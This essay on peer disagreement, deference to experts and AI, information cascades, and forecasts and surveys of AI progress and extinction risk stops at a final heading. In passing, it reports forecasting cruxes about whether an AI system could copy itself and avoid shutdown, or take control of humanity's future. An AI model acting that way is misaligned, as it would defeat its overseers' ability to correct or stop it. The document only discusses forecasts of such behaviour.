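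A theory that is false in Laudan's sense, such as Newton's theory of gravity, can still be accurate enough to use. The pessimistic induction is therefore a weak reason to doubt a theory's predictions about conditions in which scientists have tested it many times. It is a stronger reason for doubt when someone extends a theory to conditions that nobody has observed, as Kelvin did with the inside of the Earth.

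In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford (2006) argues from the record of scientists rather than the record of theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of, which is a good method only if they have thought of the right one. Stanford argues that they often had not. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without thinking of alternatives that fitted the evidence equally well and that later biologists accepted. Kelvin likewise seems not to have considered that rock might flow very slowly.

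A defender of present science can reply that many more people now look for alternatives, with better instruments. Stanford answers that large research programmes and peer review have also made science more conservative, so the extra people may be exploring much the same ideas. Which effect is larger probably varies between fields. His argument is also weaker where researchers can list all the possibilities or observe the thing directly instead of inferring it.

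In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender object that both optimists and pessimists about science ignore the base rate, the share of proposed theories that are true. Suppose 90 per cent of true theories and 5 per cent of false ones succeed in experiments. If half of 1,000 proposed theories are true, 450 true theories and 25 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory is very probably true. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, 9 true theories and about 50 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory is probably false. The experiments are equally good in both cases. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore mean only that people proposed many false ones.

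With a fair sample, a pessimist could do without the base rate by counting how many successful theories turned out to be false. But Laudan picked his examples to make a point, and there is no agreed way to count theories. Phlogiston, for example, could count as one theory or as a dozen versions. The share of successful theories that are false may also have changed since physicians explained disease by an imbalance of fluids.

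Magnus and Callender recommend giving up arguments about science as a whole and looking at the evidence for particular theories. Between these extremes are narrower classes of claims whose past successes and failures can be counted. For example, a doctor judging a new heart drug can ask how often drugs that improved a measurement, such as the number of extra heartbeats, also saved lives, without considering failed theories in other fields.

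## How far should you move towards what others believe?

Suppose a doctor looks up how often similar heart drugs saved lives, reads the trial of a new one, and forms an opinion about it. She then learns that an equally able colleague has read the same material and disagrees with her. She has learned something about her colleague but nothing new about the drug. Philosophers call this **peer disagreement**, and they have not agreed on how much it should change her mind.

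### Splitting the difference

On the **equal weight view**, the doctor should give her colleague's conclusion as much weight as her own. If she thinks the drug is 80 per cent likely to work and he thinks it is 20 per cent likely, both should move to about 50. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with the example of two friends who are equally good at judging finishes and watch the same horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did.

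Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70 per cent sure that he was right. After 100 such disagreements, he would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. He would be almost certain that he was the better judge, although nobody had ever told him who was right. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that he should be only 50 per cent sure. This holds even if the first friend does have better eyes, because he cannot discover that by comparing his opinions with his friend's.

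Elga counts someone as your peer if, before working on the question, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement. The circumstances of the disagreement can change those odds. In an example Elga takes from Christensen, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Both would have agreed beforehand that anyone who got an absurd share had probably made a mistake, so the friend who got $28 can stay confident. In the earlier restaurant case, the answers were $42 and $45. Neither is absurd, so neither friend has this reason to stay confident.

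The equal weight view seems to require people to give up their opinions on every controversial question, since thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about all of them. Elga replies that opponents in a controversy rarely consider each other peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the connected questions they have discussed, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics, so even when she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get the answer wrong. Elga argues that Ann cannot set aside her views on all the connected questions too, because she would then have no basis for judging Beth.

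This lets Ann keep her convictions, but Beth can dismiss Ann on the same grounds, so two rival schools could ignore each other indefinitely. Elga answers that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that people who differ on only a few points should move a long way towards each other. His reply does not help a newcomer to a technical dispute, who has no opinions on the connected questions and so cannot use them to choose between the schools.

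Elga also accepts that a large number of peers should overwhelm your own judgement. If you get one answer to a sum and 99 equally competent people independently get another, they are almost certainly right. Weatherson points out that Elga's view applies to itself. Able philosophers reject it, so anyone who follows it should be less than confident that it is correct.

### Does the original evidence still count?

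Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores what the evidence shows. Suppose the drug trial supports a probability of 20 per cent, so the colleague read it correctly and the doctor badly overestimated the drug. On the equal weight view, each should still move by 30 points. The result is stranger when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 30 per cent but one person arrives at 70 and the other at 90, they will settle on 80. Kelly doubts that two people can make a belief reasonable by misreading the same evidence and then averaging their estimates.

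Kelly also rejects the opposite extreme, which lets anyone who has read the evidence correctly ignore a peer who has not. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues, and each independently concludes that it contains a mistake. She should become less certain, even though all of them are wrong, because mathematicians sometimes feel just as sure of a flawed proof.

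On Kelly's **total evidence view**, both the original evidence and people's conclusions about it count. The two doctors have a trial that supports 20 per cent and two opposing opinions of equal weight. A reasonable conclusion lies somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent, and is closer to 20 if the trial is strong. Similarly, one doubter should reduce confidence in a valid proof less than confidence in a vague impression. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence. With enough peers, Kelly's view and the equal weight view lead to practically the same conclusion.

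Kelly gives the better account of which doctor was reasonable, but neither doctor can apply it directly during the disagreement. The doctor who misread the trial thinks it supports 80 per cent. If she tried to follow Kelly, she would settle somewhere between 50 and 80, which is the favouritism towards herself that Elga's horse race was meant to rule out. She can still use Kelly's point that the trial is available to both of them. If they reread it together and find the figure that one of them misunderstood, they can reach a better estimate than 50, so splitting the difference makes most sense when nobody has time to check.

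### Should an expert's view replace your own?

Most people who disagree about a technical question are not peers. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when people recognise someone as an authority, they should let the authority's view replace their own reasons instead of adding it to them. Philosophers call this **preemption**. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the track-record argument for it. If an authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting its view, and mixing in your own reasons risks making you less accurate. Huemer's two measuring devices illustrated the same point, since the less accurate device's reading never reversed the conclusion drawn from the better one.

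The argument is about averages, and a listener may know something about the case at hand. Elga describes a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent because she does not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should trust her judgement but not her figure. If P′ stands for the forecaster's probabilities and X for what only the listener knows, the listener's probability of rain should be

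P′(rain | X) instead of P′(rain).

In words, he should believe what she would believe if somebody told her about the clouds.

Outrageous claims are a harder case for preemption. Elga would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Someone who had replaced all their own reasons would have no grounds for rejecting the prediction. A defender of preemption can say that the prediction shows she is no longer an authority. But the listener can only conclude this by using his own beliefs about what falls from the sky, which preemption was supposed to exclude.

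Bayes' rule shows why the plausibility of a claim matters as well as the source's record. Suppose a forecaster announces every event that will happen, but also wrongly announces one in every 10,000 events that won't. If rain had an even chance, her announcement makes it almost certain. If an event had a one-in-a-million chance, her announcement raises it only to about 1 per cent. An excellent record is therefore enough to support an ordinary claim but not an extraordinary one. The listener needs some knowledge of the subject to tell which is which, because a claim that sounds absurd to a layperson may be routine to a specialist.

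Lange asks whether the argument from track records also applies to AI systems that outperform human experts in a narrow field, such as reading medical scans. He formulates and rejects AI Preemptionism, the view that users should replace their own reasons with the output of such a system. A doctor may assume that a very accurate system's output already reflects everything she has noticed about the patient, when the system has only analysed the image. People who get most of their information through such systems may also be unable to tell when they are being misled. And a doctor who discards her own reasons is left without any if the system gives a verdict but no reasons for it.

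Lange applies a total evidence view instead, on which the output is one reason among others. In practice, users should defer unless:

- the question is outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider.

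This is closer to preemption than it first appears, since a user who finds none of these exceptions defers. Unlike preemption, it requires users to stay skilled enough to notice the exceptions, which Lange hopes will keep experts from losing their competence. He does not say how far a user should move when an exception applies. A user who wants to disagree can also nearly always think of something the system did not consider. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his standard for an authority, though he thinks some carefully tested medical imaging systems come close.

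### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, defended a practical rule of this kind in "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" (2017). Someone following the rule identifies the people most plausibly expert in a question, adopts their view if they agree, and has little confidence in any answer if they disagree, however convincing the arguments on one side seem. The follower can still form an independent impression, but it will hardly affect their all-things-considered view.

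Lewis's rule becomes difficult when an expert argues badly about the disputed question itself. Suppose a reader has judged two doctors equally good guides to whether a sleeping pill works. One of them then defends his answer with homeopathy, the theory that diluting a substance makes it more powerful. The rule would have let the reader mark him down for using homeopathic arguments about other drugs, so it seems odd to ignore the same argument about this one. But if readers may mark experts down for their arguments on the disputed question, a reader who opposes free trade can dismiss every economist who supports it. This freedom helps only readers with good judgement, and the rule was meant to avoid relying on readers' own judgement.

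Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He argues that how far to trust an institution or profession depends on its incentives, and specifically on whether anyone in the field would gain by correcting an error. If a company's shares are clearly too cheap, anyone who notices can profit by buying them, and the buying raises the price. An amateur who thinks they have found such a bargain is almost certainly wrong. Where nobody would gain, an error can last for years even if many people know about it.

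Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He came to believe from reading economists' blogs that the Bank was creating too little money and that the country was losing a great deal of output as a result. The Bank's governors did not earn more when the economy grew, and an outsider who understood the mistake could not make money by correcting it. Such a mistake could therefore persist, even though it seemed arrogant for an outsider to claim to know better than a central bank. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began to expand the money supply much faster. Yudkowsky reported that real output, which had been trending downwards, then grew by 2.3 per cent, and he took this as confirmation.

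The confirmation is weak. Japan's output had grown by about 4 per cent in 2010, as the country recovered from the financial crisis, and by more than 1 per cent in 2012. Output hardly grew in 2014, when the government raised the sales tax. The Bank had aimed for 2 per cent inflation within about two years, but excluding the effect of the tax, inflation did not reach that level until 2022. Unemployment fell after 2013, but it had been falling since 2010. None of this shows that the old policy was right, because nobody knows what would have happened if the Bank had kept it. Supporters of the change can also argue that the Bank still did too little.

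It is also unclear how immodest Yudkowsky was, since he sided with one group of economists against a group of officials. If the relevant experts are monetary economists in general, he might have reached much the same opinion under Lewis's rule, but with less confidence. The example therefore does little to settle the dispute, which depends partly on who counts as an expert.

Yudkowsky's test is still useful for estimating how common errors are before looking at a particular policy. Suppose 30 per cent of policies are mistaken where nobody gains by correcting them, and 5 per cent where somebody does. A reader objects to 80 per cent of mistaken policies and 20 per cent of correct ones. The reader's objection is then right 63 per cent of the time where incentives are poor, but only 17 per cent where they are good. If the reader objects to correct policies as often as to mistaken ones, the objection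 adds no information, and the chances of a mistake stay at 30 and 5 per cent. People who like to disagree with experts can make up a story about bad incentives for almost any institution, so they also need evidence of their own accuracy.

### How copying spoils the evidence

Everyone in these debates accepts that other people's opinions can be evidence. But a copied opinion is weaker evidence, and the more people defer, the more of the opinions they hear are copies. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead a group of sensible people to the wrong choice. In their model of an **information cascade**, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new treatment. Each person has a private clue about whether it works and can see earlier people's choices, but not their clues.

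Suppose the treatment is as likely to work as not, each person's clue is right 70 per cent of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first person follows their clue and adopts the treatment. The second person adopts it too. The third person's clue is unfavourable, but the two earlier choices outweigh it and leave a 57 per cent chance that the treatment works. The third person therefore adopts it, just as they would have with a favourable clue. The fourth person can work this out and learns nothing from the third person's choice, so the fourth is in the same position as the third. From then on everyone adopts the treatment whatever their own clue, so their choices give later people no new information.

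A long line of such people makes the wrong choice about 25 per cent of the time, little better than the 30 per cent for one person alone. If 100 people announced their clues and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Everyone in the cascade reasons correctly, but the group does badly because others see only each person's choice, not the clue behind it. A little new public evidence can also reverse the agreement, since thousands of people may be relying on two or three clues.

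Copying distorts numerical estimates too. Suppose ten people estimate the probability that a battery additive works. One has studied it and gives 30 per cent, another has studied it separately and gives 10 per cent, and eight more copy the first. The simple average of the ten is 28 per cent, while the two independent impressions average 20. Someone who then defers to the group will report 28 per cent, and the next person will find ten people who seem to support a figure near 30. Like the guru's followers, the eight can at most show that the first person is a good source. (People can also share errors without copying each other, which the formula for correlated experts allows for.)

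Even 20 per cent is only a rough answer. Averaging is reasonable if the two people studied the same evidence and read it differently. If they both started from even odds and studied completely separate evidence, their reasons for doubt reinforce each other, and the odds should be multiplied. Multiplying 3:7 by 1:9 gives 1:21, or about 5 per cent. Choosing between these methods requires knowing what each estimate is based on.

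### Saying whose opinion it is

The simplest remedy is to report your independent impression separately from your all-things-considered view. Someone might say that their own reading of the tests gives 10 per cent, and that they move to 20 per cent after allowing for what others think. A listener can then combine the independent impressions without counting anyone's opinion twice.

Many people have no independent impression to report, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that they should say so. He used to work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, to help make advanced AI safer. When people asked him why in 2016, he gave a theoretical explanation. He now wishes he had said that his main reasons were that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks that people trying to reduce the danger from AI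 put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build dangerous systems, partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky. If they had said whom they were following, critics could have answered one person's argument instead of what looked like a consensus.

A follow-up post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, turns this into practical advice. People who repeat a claim should name the source, so that listeners who hear it again can tell whether it comes from the same place. They should also separate what they observed from what they read. For example, someone comparing two vaccines could report what a search turned up and add that they had taken both and had fewer side effects from one. Anyone challenged on a borrowed opinion can refer the critic to the person they got it from, and explain what would make them stop trusting that person. If you can't recall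 any argument for a belief, or any evidence that would change your mind, you may have borrowed it.

Commenting on the original post, Wei Dai, who has also written about decision theory and AI risk, objected to the example. He argued that people who planned to spend their careers on the danger from AI could have studied the strategic questions themselves, and said he had thought at the time that several of Yudkowsky's judgements were mistaken. Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of those questions could take a career to study, and that he had often told newcomers to defer less. Wei Dai is right that labels do not correct a mistaken leader. But with labels, people would have seen how few of them had examined the strategy for themselves, and so where more independent work was needed.

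Another commenter preferred that people answer a challenge with the best arguments they know, since this helps everyone test those arguments. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should give both the real cause of their belief and the best argument for it. A more serious obstacle is that admitting to deference can make a person look ignorant. People will only admit that an opinion is borrowed if listeners treat "I have not studied this, but I trust her" as a respectable answer.

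### Why a researcher and a decision-maker may use different views

A borrowed opinion also comes without the detail behind it. *Dangers of deference*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people cannot use such an opinion to guide action well or update it correctly on new evidence. Someone whose only reason to believe an additive works is that a chemist said so doesn't know whether a disappointing test at low temperature matters. A researcher faces questions like this every day, so she needs her own model, even if the chemist's overall verdict is more reliable than hers.

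Research groups also gain when their members try different approaches. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches to a problem will work, and one researcher is enough to find out whether an approach works. The best all-things-considered view gives the most popular approach a 19 per cent chance and each of the others 9 per cent. If ten researchers all choose the most popular approach, the group has a 19 per cent chance of success. If each tries a different one, the group is certain to succeed. A researcher can therefore reasonably follow her independent impression when choosing what to work on, while admitting that her approach has only a 9 per cent chance of working. John Perry had good reason to think Kelvin the better physicist, but physics gained because he examined Kelvin's assumptions anyway.

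A patient choosing a treatment, or a minister deciding whether to approve a dam, usually has to make one choice and live with it. They need the most accurate probability they can get, which means taking other people's beliefs into account. But if a minister's ten advisers have all adjusted their estimates to match those of the most respected adviser, she may hear one opinion ten times. She will learn more if she asks each adviser for an independent impression and the evidence behind it before they meet, then combines the answers herself.

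## What have forecasts and surveys about AI shown?

Advisers often disagree about advanced AI, but some kinds of forecast now have a track record. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and since 2022 researchers have collected forecasts that can be scored. The early predicted dates that have passed were too soon. Many recent forecasts underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, but nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe.

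### Always about twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date about 20 years away is close enough to be exciting, but few people will come back to check it. People who were tracking real progress should have expected the remaining time to shrink as the years passed.

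Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that this comparison came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The claim still appeared years later. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, an article about a 2023 survey, cites research from 2012 as showing that experts had predicted AI no better than the public.

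The failed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive resemble false alarms about new technologies. They are a reason to distrust anyone who names a date without explaining how they got it, but they are poor evidence about how far away human-level AI is now.

### A tournament about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Eighty were **superforecasters**, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The other 89 were experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity. They all worked in four stages, first alone and later in teams that included both groups. FRI rewarded them for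 accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by FRI, gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
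| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but by a smaller margin. Months of discussion, with a reward for persuading people, hardly narrowed the gap.

Each group had a possible bias. People seldom choose to study extinction unless they already think it fairly likely, so the experts' median may partly reflect who enters the field. The superforecasters earned their title by forecasting questions that mostly closed within two years. Neither they nor the experts could practise forecasting as far ahead as the end of the century with the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein's test requires.

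### Scoring the near-term questions

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, partly to test whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about long-run risk. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

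| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

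Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a habit of expecting rapid change in their own subject more than their understanding of AI.

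Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But as individuals, neither group beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that simple rules do well on questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

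FRI then compared each person's accuracy with their view of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. The people who forecast best over three years were about as worried about AI as those who forecast worst.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. Others thought the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas in April and May 2023 by bringing 22 people together to discuss only AI, at greater length. Eleven were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Most of them came on the recommendation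 of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, or of other people in the effective altruism movement.

Sceptics and concerned participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, during which they had to summarise that person's view.

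| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Another had moved some probability from extinction to AI taking control without destroying humanity, an outcome the definition did not count.

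Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. They then looked for a **crux**, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, and asked for questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030. Their report includes a worked example. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent, thinks some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and would cut the risk to 6.2 per cent if it did. If it did not happen, the participant would have to raise the risk to 29.7 per cent, because

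0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

At least half the participants in each group had a crux at least this informative, but the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. Sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help create lethal technologies, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI systems safe.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, and the absence of one would reassure the others. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

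The two groups disagreed more about what would happen after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, at 30 per cent, and concerned participants put it at 40 per cent.

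A disagreement about how to reason underlay these differences. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. Both groups thought that knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would indicate new evidence, but it shows how much even these participants relied on sources.

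The study is small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how often discussion works in general. The gap may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

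FRI now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that experts and superforecasters differed little, and that when they did differ, the experts usually expected more progress. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that by the survey of April and May 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect more progress than the experts on some questions.

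One question used METR's **time horizon**, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Forecasters estimated when an AI model would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

They also predicted the longest time horizon, at 80 per cent success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had risen most of the way to both forecasts in under three weeks. With more than seven months left for it to rise further, both medians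 will probably prove too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI similarly suggested, based on recent test results, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) still seemed much further off. FRI defined it as a commercially available system that can do at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a top professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

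The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people to predict the panel's opinion instead of the technology itself. Someone who thinks other panellists will be slow to recognise AGI should therefore give a later date than the one on which they expect AGI to arrive. FRI had already had trouble with questions about what other people would think. It revised its account of one such question after readers pointed out an error in how it had reported the question in 2025.

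In its next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI asked about a disaster caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, citing a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.4 per cent. Both figures roughly doubled when FRI asked people to assume rapid AI progress.

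In 2022 the corresponding medians were 12 per cent for experts and 2.13 per cent for superforecasters, so the gap is now much smaller. But the experts' median may have fallen because the panel changed. The 2026 panel includes many economists, policy researchers and people from industry, while the earlier one included specialists in extinction. More surprisingly, the superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe is almost the same as before, although they had badly underestimated AI progress and now expect it to be fast. They may never have thought the danger depended much on speed, though that fits poorly with the doubling. Something else may have reassured them, or different superforecasters may have answered.

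### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked a much larger group the same kind of question since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) covers people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives the year by which researchers thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

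| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If people take all the available evidence into account, later evidence should be as likely to lengthen their estimates as to shorten them. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers kept underestimating progress. They don't prove it, because three revisions can often go the same way by chance and each survey had different respondents.

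The latest answers were also nearly two years old when they appeared, because AI Impacts collected them in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to build its list. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups had responded to the previous survey at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but people who worry about AI could still be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

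The dates depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over all human work, the date for an even chance was 2042 if the question was about every task and 2098 if it was about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. People may have been thinking about laws and customs when they heard "occupation", but AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Most respondents cannot have based both dates on one consistent model of AI progress. A journalist could use the same survey to report that researchers expect full automation within a generation or only near the end of the century.

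The answers about extinction are less sensitive to wording. In 2024 the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the average was 18.3 per cent. In 2023, three versions of the question had a median answer of 5 per cent and a fourth had a median of 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

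The rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent may reflect a much smaller change than a doubling of concern. When three versions of the 2024 question are combined, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred of them had answered lower, the median would have dropped below 10, and since people like round numbers, it could have been 5 again. The share who gave at least 10 per cent is a steadier measure than the median.

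AI researchers know how AI systems work, but they are not trained to estimate the probability of unprecedented events. The survey is good evidence that many of them take the danger seriously and that they disagree about what to do. When asked which speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster than at present, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

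### A forecast graded by its authors

Surveys collect conclusions without the reasoning behind them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, includes its reasoning. It describes month by month how AI might speed up its own development, and its authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, also published the forecasting models behind it.

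Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario, *AI 2027*. It reported that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. *AI 2027* had overestimated progress, whereas FRI's experts had underestimated it.

The authors did this grading themselves, so they decided what counted as a prediction and how to judge statements without numbers. The unflattering result makes deliberate bias less likely, but an independent grader could still have reached a different figure. *AI 2027* is also a single scenario without a probability for each event, so nobody can give it a Brier score and compare it directly with the tournament forecasts.

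The group's original forecasting model extends METR's time horizons to estimate when an AI system will become so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's advantage is that readers can see which part to change if they disagree. For example, anyone who thinks METR's measurements exaggerate what AI can do in a real office can alter that step and see how the estimate changes. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group reports that it has improved the model and the evidence behind it, and that its expected dates have moved slightly earlier.

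### Do the scores test the two methods?

The split between experts and superforecasters in these results only loosely matches the split between object-level analysis and source-based reasoning, or between models and base rates. The concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study argued from a base rate when they pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. One of them lowered a forecast after learning more about how often this had happened. Sceptics argued from mechanisms when they said that killing people in remote places would be hard, or that an AI with great mental abilities would still need physical ones. The model behind *AI 2027* starts from a trend line, and Kokotajlo himself had found trend lines on both the "inside view" and the "outside view" lists.

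The two groups also differed in their training, what they had read and whom they talked to. If experts forecast a test score better, any of these differences could be the reason. To compare the methods, researchers would need to assign forecasters to them at random, as Buehler and colleagues did with their students. Half the forecasters could work only from trends and past cases while the other half built causal models, with everyone answering the same questions.

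Even a clear result about forecasts of test scores might not apply to forecasts of catastrophe. Forecasting a score mainly requires knowing how fast scores have been rising and what companies plan to spend. Forecasting extinction also requires a view of what goals AI systems will have, how governments will react and whether people could recover control. A person could be excellent at the first and only average at the second, which would explain FRI's near-zero correlations. But 38 answered questions are a small sample, and an imprecise measure of skill can hide a real connection. FRI will have a larger test in 2030, when many more of the tournament's questions close.

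### Should anyone defer to superforecasters?

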